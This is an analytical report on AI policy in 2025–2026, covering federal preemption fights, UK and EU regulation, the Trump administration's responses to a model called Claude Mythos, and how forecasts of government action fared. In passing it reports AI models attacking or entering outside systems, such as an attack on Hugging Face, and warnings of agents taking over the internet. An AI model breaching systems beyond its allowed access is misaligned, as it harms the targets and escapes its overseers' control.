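Federalism fits the outcome better than ideology. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties had written to congressional leaders to oppose the moratorium. Their states already had AI laws to defend, or they expected to want some. A small-government conservative can object to Washington overriding state law as easily as to a state regulating companies. Blackburn also had a state law to protect, which may have mattered more than her party or personal traits.

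### Federal bills and preemption after the midterms

The vote did not settle whether federal law should override state AI laws. Trump tried to weaken those laws by executive order in December 2025, but an order cannot repeal them, and supporters of a federal override went back to Congress.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 proposed blocking state laws for three years and, in exchange, requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks that covered catastrophic risk. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would also require independent audits and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers. A bill led by a California Republican therefore included an obligation that Newsom, a California Democrat,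 had rejected two years earlier.

Other bills also had sponsors from both parties. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed requiring a "kill switch" for the most powerful models and allowing the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that no bill had enough support to pass. Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-regulate". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

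Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, and that strong AI legislation now looked much more likely. Democrats plan bills that would require independent testing of advanced models and clarify when developers are liable for harm, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

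The change of party will affect which bills reach a vote in 2027, but it will have much less effect on which ones become law, because Trump can veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even at the top of Hashim's range, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to do that. They would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority block most bills. The difference between 51 and 56 Democratic senators therefore matters a great deal for bills Trump might sign, but little for bills he is certain to veto.

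Democrats have ways around a veto. Ed Mills of the investment bank Raymond James told Reuters that they could put AI rules into bills that Congress has to pass every year, and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Franzen (2026) adds in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats can now investigate companies, bargain over spending and block nominees, none of which needs the president's signature.

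State laws also give Trump a reason to bargain. If he vetoes a federal bill, the laws of California, New York and Illinois stay in force, and he dislikes those too. He might prefer moderate national rules that replaced them. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute article, argues that the threat of a veto could produce this kind of light-touch law. Democrats could refuse, as a commission of House Democrats did in June, and wait for a different president. If the two sides agree, the most likely result is a law about as strict as the state laws it overrides.

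Individual leaders could still affect how hard Democrats push on AI, though a Senate majority leader could do little about a presidential veto. Chuck Schumer, the favourite to become majority leader, named electricity costs from data centres as a priority. His challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, released a plan that included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Van Hollen was answering a letter from another Democratic senator, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had asked both candidates for a "day-one plan" on AI and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more advanced versions of themselves (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Because both candidates belong to the same party, any difference in what they bring to the floor would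 be due to the leader rather than the party.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's best-known step on frontier AI came under a Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In November 2023 he hosted the first international summit on AI safety and announced the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He argued against rushing to regulate, and developers gave the institute access to their models voluntarily. Ideology would have predicted this voluntary approach fairly well, but not how quickly the government acted or that it moved towards greater involvement. Sunak himself may have mattered, since he took an unusual personal interest in the subject and could set up the institute without a new law.

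Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won a majority of more than 150 seats, and the new government said in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass, that it would seek to legislate. It then postponed the bill repeatedly and had not introduced it by the start of 2026. Labour kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Conservatives had founded, but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

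The same sentence of the manifesto also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and in 2025 parliament passed a law against making such images of adults without their consent. The party, the prime minister and the majority were the same for both promises, so they don't explain why only one made quick progress. A ban on explicit deepfakes has few powerful opponents. Binding rules on frontier developers would fall mainly on American companies whose investment the government wanted, at a time when Trump was attacking foreign regulation of American technology. Economic dependence on an industry based elsewhere is therefore the best explanation, even though Britain has few frontier developers of its own to protect.

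Parties governing Britain alone have at least partly kept about 86 per cent of their pledges, according to Thomson and colleagues, and Labour has until the next election, due by 2029, to keep this one. A forecaster who took the pledge to mean a law within 18 months would have been wrong, and would have made the opposite error about the Conservatives. However, the delay does not prove that the pledge was worthless as evidence.

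### The European Union

The European Union has gone furthest towards binding rules. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with support from the centre-left, the liberals and most of the centre-right. The act generally requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

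The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models came close to being much weaker. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of these models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France had a centrist government, Germany had a coalition led by the centre-left, and Italy had a right-wing coalition, so ideology is unlikely to explain why they took the same position. A wish to protect domestic companies explains it for at least France and Germany, which hoped their young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would compete with American ones.

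In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed delaying another part of the act, the rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit. Those rules were due in August 2026, and the proposal would have delayed some until as late as December 2027. By spring 2026 the Parliament and the member governments had backed a delay. The proposal left the main duties for the most powerful models in place, so a forecaster could learn little about catastrophic risk from headlines about Europe retreating from AI regulation.

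Party may explain some of the loosening of the AI Act, because the European elections of June 2024 moved the Parliament to the right. But the Commission had the same centre-right president, Ursula von der Leyen, when it proposed the act and when it proposed the delay. Worries about falling behind America and China grew between the two proposals, as did lobbying by European companies.

The EU's institutions best explain why it delayed the rules instead of abolishing them. The Commission has to propose any change to the AI Act, and the Parliament and a large majority of member governments have to agree to it. This process made the act slow to pass, at three years from proposal to adoption, and makes it hard to undo. Biden's executive order on AI needed only his signature, and the next president revoked it on his first day in office.

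## The Trump administration's AI decisions, 2025–2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, as his party had promised. Since then his administration has forced one company to withdraw its most capable models, and Trump has both dismissed the danger of an AI takeover as a hoax and signed a safety accord with six companies. Journalists and lawyers have reconstructed many of these decisions day by day, so we can examine what caused each one as well as whether it matched his party's position.

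### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method for working out why a particular event happened. A researcher lists in advance the steps that each possible explanation implies, then checks dated records for them. The researcher uses details from one government, such as who saw a draft, when they saw it and what they changed, rather than comparing many governments.

A detail is useful if it is much more likely under one explanation than under another. For two explanations, A and B,

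new odds of A against B = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance if B is true)

Political scientists call two extreme tests of an explanation the hoop test and the smoking gun. An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing proves little. For example, if alarm about a new AI model caused an executive order, officials must have learned about the model before they planned the order. A smoking gun is evidence that would be hard to explain any other way, such as a diary entry in which the president gives the reason for a decision. Failing to find one proves little, because presidents rarely write their reasons down.

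The table applies the method to four explanations of Trump's AI policy.

| Explanation | What we should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology: Trump opposed regulation throughout | Measures stay voluntary, whatever the news | A binding restriction on an American developer |
| Evidence: signs of danger changed policy | Control tightens soon after new signs of danger | Control loosens while the signs get worse |
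| Last conversation: Trump did what the latest caller wanted | Reversals follow private talks, without new facts | A policy survives the latest caller's objections |
| Weak constraints: nobody could stop sudden changes | Policy swings most where the president can act alone | Courts or Congress block the swings |

Anyone who now lists what each explanation would have led people to expect already knows what happened and can easily choose expectations that fit. A fairer test would use only what an observer could have expected from each explanation in January 2025. More than one explanation can also be true. For instance, weak constraints could explain why policy changed so fast but not why it changed in a particular direction.

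### The pledge and the first year

Biden's order, which the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal, imposed fairly little on companies. Adam Conner points out in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order contained only two main kinds of rules for AI and cloud companies. The better known required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

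Federal testing of advanced AI models continued after the repeal. Biden's administration had set up an institute in the Commerce Department to do this testing, and Trump's administration kept it under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the center has voluntary agreements with major developers to check models for risks that include cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A forecaster could have predicted the repeal from the pledge, but would have been wrong to predict an end to testing as well.

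The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, was mostly about removing rules, building data centres and exporting American AI, but it also called for evaluating frontier models for national security risks. In December Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he directed the justice department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that summer to drop a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, so Trump was attempting by executive order part of what Congress had refused to do.

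Until spring 2026, then, a forecaster could do well on AI with little more than the party's general dislike of regulation.

### Claude Mythos and the factions

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security holes in software that the company limited access to a small group of partners. Although Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over a contract, officials took the announcement seriously. O'Brien reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, soon called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the risk.

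By early May the White House's cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state or local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department also announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Trump's advisers and allies disagreed about how far to go. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI and crypto "czar", was the best-known of the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Those in Trump's circle argue that delay would let China overtake the United States. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks has blamed alarm about AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials.

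Bessent reportedly belonged to a group that took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted an order on them. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that his influence after Mythos may explain why the planned order put the Treasury, rather than a cybersecurity agency, in charge of coordinating repairs to vulnerable software.

The strongest demand came in May, when Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and more than 60 other figures from the president's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement urged Trump to require testing of advanced models. Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute this to the movement's deep suspicion of Silicon Valley.

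All these people supported the same Republican president. In early May, an observer who knew only which party was in power could reasonably have predicted no new policy, a voluntary review or compulsory tests.

### The cancelled signing

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

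Sacks had called Trump that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", and "derailed it", one official told reporters. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American companies and give China the lead. Trump then told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Another source explained the decision by saying that Trump "just hates regulation".

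Frazier and Rozenshtein see the episode as evidence that AI policy depended on whomever Trump had spoken to last. They also criticise the administration for having no reliable process to settle disagreements about frontier AI. Most of the draft, they note, would have required the government to protect its own computers, and the part about new models was voluntary and explicitly ruled out licensing. They argue that if an order this mild could fail after a few calls, the accelerationists' real objection was to the government having any settled role.

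Trump still signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, described the text as "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive change, a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. The lobbying firm BGR found a second, the addition of the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some people in the industry had wanted a review period of only 14 days.

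Cutting the period to 30 days addressed the complaint that a review would slow companies down. It did not address Sacks's larger worry that a voluntary system could turn into licensing, because the draft already promised not to create a licensing system when he called. The call seems to have delayed the order and may have helped weaken it, but it did not change the basic policy.

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of how well the model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The text in the Federal Register includes no test for whether a model could escape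 human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

The White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

### Export controls on Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration imposed a compulsory restriction. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its Mythos and Fable models. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown called this extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government did not publish the letter. Anthropic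 disabled access to both models and said that the order cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations. The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of partners. Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing* reports that OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of government access process to "become the long-term default". On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks" (the danger that the models would reach the wrong people) in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By 8 July the administration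 had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios.

CNBC reported in mid-July that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. One of its anonymous sources expected future releases to need the government's explicit approval of the partners. A White House official denied this and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). In early August the White House finished the framework for its voluntary reviews but chose not to publish it, so only a select group of companies would know the details (Forlini (2026), *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

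Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though none would alone. The government sets secret standards, chooses who gets a model early and tells companies when they can release it to everyone. Companies can refuse in theory, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, but some people on the right came to the same view. In June a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done* (2026), called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

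Conner is right about June. Anthropic needed an actual licence for 18 days, and OpenAI changed its launch plans because the government asked. The evidence for a lasting system is weaker, since it depends partly on anonymous accounts and on a framework that outsiders have not seen. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as keeping government customers. The clearest test would come if a company refused a review and released its model anyway. If it suffered no penalty, the system would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper.

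Many people who had wanted less regulation disliked the result. AI executives told Politico that the improvised restrictions were more damaging than anything Biden had proposed (Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution pointed out that cutting off foreign users also undermined the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad (Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*). Trump's ideology failed to predict the June controls, which also hurt two of his main goals for the industry, fast growth and exports.

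### From "hoax" to accord

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet, and cited a July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, another AI company. Two days later Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

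In the same series of posts, Trump said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He rejected general rules while claiming credit for restraining a particular company. More than a dozen Republicans in Congress publicly disagreed with him about the danger.

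On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
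- a separate internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

The accord's outside auditor goes beyond what California's SB 53 requires. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility of later laws, and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump.

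On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the White House used the new term in the title of *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). The new name put no duties on developers, although Congress could use the definition in a future law.

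On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

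Trump's language changed more than his policy did that autumn. A president could oppose robust regulation and still accept voluntary guardrails such as the June order and the accord. Anyone forecasting policy from his speeches would have expected a retreat in mid-September and tougher rules in early November, but the federal government neither adopted nor repealed any binding rule for developers in either month.

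### How far ideology held

The next table classifies the main decisions by direction and legal form.

| Date | Decision | Control over AI developers | Legal form for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Repeal of Biden's order | Less | Removed binding duties |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Mostly less | No new duties |
| December 2025 | Order against state laws | Less | No new duties |
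| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | More | Voluntary |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls on Anthropic | More | Binding |
| 26 June 2026 | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | More | Voluntary on paper |
| 30 June 2026 | End of the export controls | Less | Removed a binding restriction |
| 29 September 2026 | Industry accord | More | Voluntary |

Trump's ideology predicted whether his AI measures would be legally binding much better than it predicted whether they would increase or reduce government control. Four of the eight decisions increased control, all four after Mythos, but only the letter to Anthropic legally bound a developer. The best evidence that ideology still mattered is Trump's choice of an unenforceable accord in the autumn, when he had political cover to impose rules. By then, several companies had disclosed that their models had got into outside systems, and the heads of OpenAI and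 Anthropic were asking for more government involvement.

The administration claimed to be consistent. In June it said the new order would keep the United States "the global leader in AI innovation" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Basu also thinks Trump has favoured faster AI development from the start.

The export controls are the main problem for this account. They can reasonably be seen as consistent with Trump's ideology, because officials had begun to treat the models as weapons rather than products, and his 2025 order restricting some virus research fits the same pattern. But no one in 2025 could have predicted from his ideology that officials would change their view of the models by June 2026.

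### Whether evidence of danger moved policy

The argument that evidence prompted Trump's first order on testing frontier models rests mainly on timing. He had been in office for almost 15 months when Anthropic announced Mythos, and he signed the order 56 days later. If he had been equally likely to sign it on any day between his inauguration and early December 2026, the chance that he would sign it within those 56 days would have been about 8 per cent.

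That calculation slightly overstates the link, since people noticed Mythos partly because of what the government did next. If people could have singled out any of five announcements in the same way, the chance of the order closely following at least one of them could have been as high as 41 per cent. But the content of the order also points to Mythos. The NSA's tests cover cyber capabilities, which Mythos was known for, and leave out biological weapons, which had worried AI researchers for years. The plans also began after the announcement, so the explanation passes its hoop test.

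Evidence seems to have affected the accord as well. Companies promised to keep their models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, and three of the signatories had recently disclosed such incidents.

However, if evidence had been the only influence, the government should have been stricter in September than in June. The June controls responded to what a model might do, and by September models had attacked outside systems. Yet the administration had lifted its only binding restriction and put nothing binding in its place. This may be partly because the warnings had also changed. A bank or an intelligence agency can check a list of security holes, but Amodei was also predicting what future models might do. He was also a leading opponent of the administration, which made his warnings easier to dismiss. The Danish councillors made a similar mistake when they misread figures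 they disliked.

The controls on Anthropic may not have been a response to danger. The Pentagon had been trying since February to have the company labelled a "supply chain risk", and Conner suggests that the government deserves little benefit of the doubt, given its record of punishing opponents. On the day Trump signed the June order, Londoño, the Cato Institute analyst, had warned that the government could "weaponize" its new discretion against companies like Anthropic.

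Officials also held back GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had no comparable fight with them, which suggests that revenge was not the whole explanation. They were much gentler with OpenAI, though, giving it a request and Anthropic a legal order. Plausibly, worry about hacking made officials want to restrict both companies' models, and their feud with Anthropic made them treat it more harshly. OpenAI's cooperation could also explain the difference. Conner accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos.

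### How much the last conversation mattered

Sacks's call probably caused the cancellation. Trump repeated much of the argument that Sacks had reportedly made to him hours earlier, and no new fact about AI had emerged that morning.

The signing twelve days later weakens the explanation that the latest caller usually decides policy. Suppose, using invented figures, that a last-minute cancellation after a private call has a 60 per cent chance if that explanation is right, and a 20 per cent chance if Trump has fairly settled views and only bargains over terms. The cancellation then triples the odds that the latest caller usually decides. But signing nearly the same text within a fortnight might have a 20 per cent chance if the latest caller decides and a 50 per cent chance if Trump was bargaining, which multiplies the odds by 0.4. Together, the two events multiply the odds by 3 × 0.4, or 1.2,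 so the odds barely change.

The phone-call explanation is testable only if someone names the conversation in advance or finds a record of it. Otherwise it could fit any outcome, because a president talks to somebody every day. For example, its supporters could reply that somebody else, perhaps Bessent, was the last to speak to Trump before 2 June, and that may be true.

Two later events fit this explanation badly. In July, after a Chinese company released a model that nearly matched the best American ones, Sacks publicly warned that the United States could lose the AI race if it kept getting bogged down. The White House still finished its review framework a few weeks later. In September, Trump reportedly met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who by the weekend was publicly backing slower development. The following Monday, Trump called the danger a hoax. During a live interview that day,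 he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who agreed that people were too alarmed. Trump seems to have been looking for support for a view he already held.

Personal access therefore probably affected the timing and strength of the June order more than its direction. Sacks may have helped to delay it by twelve days and shorten the review period by 60 days, but he did not persuade Trump to abandon it. These changes could matter a great deal to a company with a model almost ready to launch, but they would have been very difficult to forecast, because neither the invited executives nor most of the White House knew that the call was coming.

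### Power to act alone

Trump made every large change in this sequence without a vote in Congress. He could repeal Biden's order, cancel a ceremony and sign a new order by himself. His commerce secretary could restrict a company with an unpublished letter and announce on social media that the restriction had ended. J. Benton Heath, writing in Just Security, found key parts of the June order "undefined or inscrutable" and argued that readers should ask how it would give more power to both the White House and industry. Axios called the result a "shadow AI policy" made of interventions in individual companies without clear rules (*AI+ Government*).

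Policy moved much less where Trump needed other people's agreement. Congress had not overridden state AI laws, so California's law stayed in force despite his December order. He could by order change what the federal government calls the technology, but he had to ask Congress to write "super intelligence" into law. The administration also had to defend its treatment of Anthropic in federal court. The weak-constraints explanation implies this contrast and accounts for it better than any other.

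But Trump was just as free to act in 2025, when his AI policy hardly moved, so weak constraints allowed the changes of 2026 without causing them. They let Mythos, a phone call or a feud affect policy within days, whereas a law would have taken months. This is why Frazier and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to act. In May they warned that, without an orderly process, the next serious threat would lead to a panicked response and probably to overreach. The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic 17 days later. Frazier and Rozenshtein were less accurate about legal form, since they had also described voluntary measures as the most this administration would accept.

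Weak constraints on an administration give forecasters a reason to be less confident about everything else. An administration that can reverse itself with a letter may be on either side of a question when a forecast comes due, even if its general outlook stays the same. A forecast can therefore be quite safe for an average month but not for a particular day. For example, a January 2025 forecast that no American developer would need a federal licence to let foreigners use its model would have been right on all but 18 days up to early December 2026, but wrong if the question was whether such a licence would ever be required.

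### What could settle the disagreement

The evaluation of "diversion risks" that Lutnick cited may be the most useful document for explaining the controls. If officials had found a specific danger in Anthropic's models before 12 June, evidence of risk would become a much better explanation. Retaliation would look more likely if they wrote the evaluation only after the company complained. Records of the calls and edits between 21 May and 2 June could show who cut the review period to 30 days and whether Trump had ever meant to abandon the order.

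The review framework would show how voluntary the system is. According to Conner's later article in Lawfare (Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*), the administration had still not released it by mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. A list of the models officials had examined, with their planned and actual release dates, would be even more useful. If models with equally strong hacking skills waited about as long regardless of their makers' relations with the White House, that would support the evidence explanation, whereas longer waits for the president's critics would point to personal influence.

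Future decisions may also help show which explanation is right. If Sacks or Bessent loses influence, the theory that Trump follows whoever spoke to him last predicts a sharp change in policy, while the ideological explanation predicts very little change. A court ruling that limited letters like the one to Anthropic would test how much the policy swings depended on weak constraints. If the new Democratic Congress sends Trump a bill making the accord's audits compulsory, his decision will be better evidence of his ideology than any speech. He has already accepted the audits, so a veto would probably mean that he objects to requiring them by law.

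Even complete records could not separate Trump's influence from his party's, because he was president throughout. Another Republican might have listened to Bannon and required tests in May, or listened to Sacks and signed nothing. The eight decisions in the table are also not independent. For example, the letter to Anthropic gave more force to the request to OpenAI two weeks later. One surprising case can't show how often governments depart from their ideology.

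The record does not show what a Democratic president would have done. Kamala Harris, the party's 2024 candidate, would probably have kept Biden's order, so developers would have continued to report their tests. If so, the parties differed partly in timing, because Trump's administration took more than 16 months to issue its own formal order on frontier models. The orders also differed in substance, because only Biden's made reporting compulsory. Harris might also have responded to Mythos with much stricter rules or, like Newsom and Hochul, preferred weaker rules than her party wanted.

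## How forecasts of government responses have fared

Experts, volunteers and gamblers have published many forecasts of what governments would do. Enough of the outcomes are now known to show how often such forecasts are right, and whether knowing the party in power helps. Guesses about what a President Harris would have done cannot be checked this way.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of political forecasting. Between the 1980s and 2003 he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. For most questions, they estimated the chances of three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same.

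Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave all three answers an equal chance, and worse than a rule that extended recent trends. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

The experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on their politics, which made little difference. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between two types, which he took from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big idea, while foxes combine many smaller ideas and expect exceptions. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, who did worst on long-range questions about their own specialist subjects, probably because they knew enough to explain away any doubt.

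Hedgehogs gave more extreme probabilities, so their errors were larger when they were wrong. They also learned less from their mistakes. Tetlock asked some experts in advance how far an outcome would change their minds. When that outcome happened, many changed their minds much less than they had said they would, and said they had been nearly right or had only got the timing wrong.

Someone who predicts every government's response from its ideology is forecasting like a hedgehog, relying on one big idea. A fox would use ideology too, but would also consider who can block a policy and how often similar policies pass. Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs but still not good forecasters, and formal statistical models outperformed both.

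Later tournaments were more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, had university teams compete on about 500 questions about world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The project gave a randomly chosen group of them about an hour of training, which included how to use base rates, and this improved Brier scores by roughly 10 per cent over a year. The most accurate 2 per cent of volunteers, whom the project called superforecasters, mostly stayed accurate in later years, so their accuracy was not just luck.

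Most of the tournament questions closed within a year. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that careful people can forecast a vote on an AI bill less than a year away, but weak evidence that anyone can forecast AI law in 2035.

### Prices before the event

People on a prediction market buy shares that pay out only if an event happens, so the share price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Several markets covered government decisions on AI in 2024 and 2025.

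While Newsom was considering SB 1047, forecasters argued about whether to rely on the base rate. California governors veto about 15 per cent of bills, according to the online discussion *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, but traders put the chance that he would veto this one near 50 per cent. Two participants gave higher estimates of 60 and 80 per cent. They argued that Nancy Pelosi's opposition to a state bill was very unusual, and that Newsom, who had national ambitions, had more reason than a state legislator to avoid offending her and the technology industry.

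On 17 September 2024, Governor Newsom said publicly that SB 1047 could have a "chilling effect", especially on open-source developers (Fortune, 2024). On 20 September, traders on Manifold's play-money market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the chance of a veto at 77 per cent. The probability of the bill becoming law was 23 per cent on a related Manifold market, whose question was copied from the forecasting site Metaculus. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

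A forecaster who relied on the 15 per cent base rate would have had a squared error of 0.72, against 0.05 for the traders. A forecast based on Newsom's party would also have been wrong. The traders did better because they paid attention to the governor himself, although by then he had strongly hinted at what he might do.

The repeal of Biden's order was easier to predict. The last forecast on Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) gave an 88.5 per cent chance that a president would revoke or substantially amend the order before November 2028. Improve the News' *Will Trump rescind Bidens AI safety order* collects dated predictions, including one from three days after the 2024 election in which the economist Samuel Hammond called a "day one repeal" likely. Hammond got both the direction and the timing right. He could rely on a specific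 pledge, which Trump could keep without anyone else's agreement.

Forecasters did much worse at predicting legislation. In June 2025 Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 47 per cent, and a similar market on New York at 24 per cent. The California market resolved yes that October, after Newsom signed SB 53, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. In January 2025, 25 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* gave Congress a 65 per cent chance of passing such a bill before 2026. By November the forecast had fallen to 1 per cent.

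The next table scores these five prices. It assumes that the RAISE Act counted as an AI safety law and that Congress passed no bill that met the federal question's criteria.

| What happened | Date of forecast | Chance forecasters gave it | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoed SB 1047 | September 2024 | 77% | 0.05 |
| Trump revoked Biden's order | Last forecast before the repeal | 88.5% | 0.01 |
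| California passed an AI safety law in 2025 | June 2025 | 47% | 0.28 |
| New York passed an AI safety law in 2025 | June 2025 | 24% | 0.58 |
| Congress passed no AI regulation bill in 2025 | January 2025 | 35% | 0.42 |

The markets' average score is 0.27, slightly worse than saying 50 per cent every time. Someone who was certain that Democrats would restrict AI and Republicans would not would have got four of the five right and scored 0.20. This slightly favours ideology as a predictor. The prices come from whichever web pages somebody happened to save, not from a representative sample, and some markets had very few traders.

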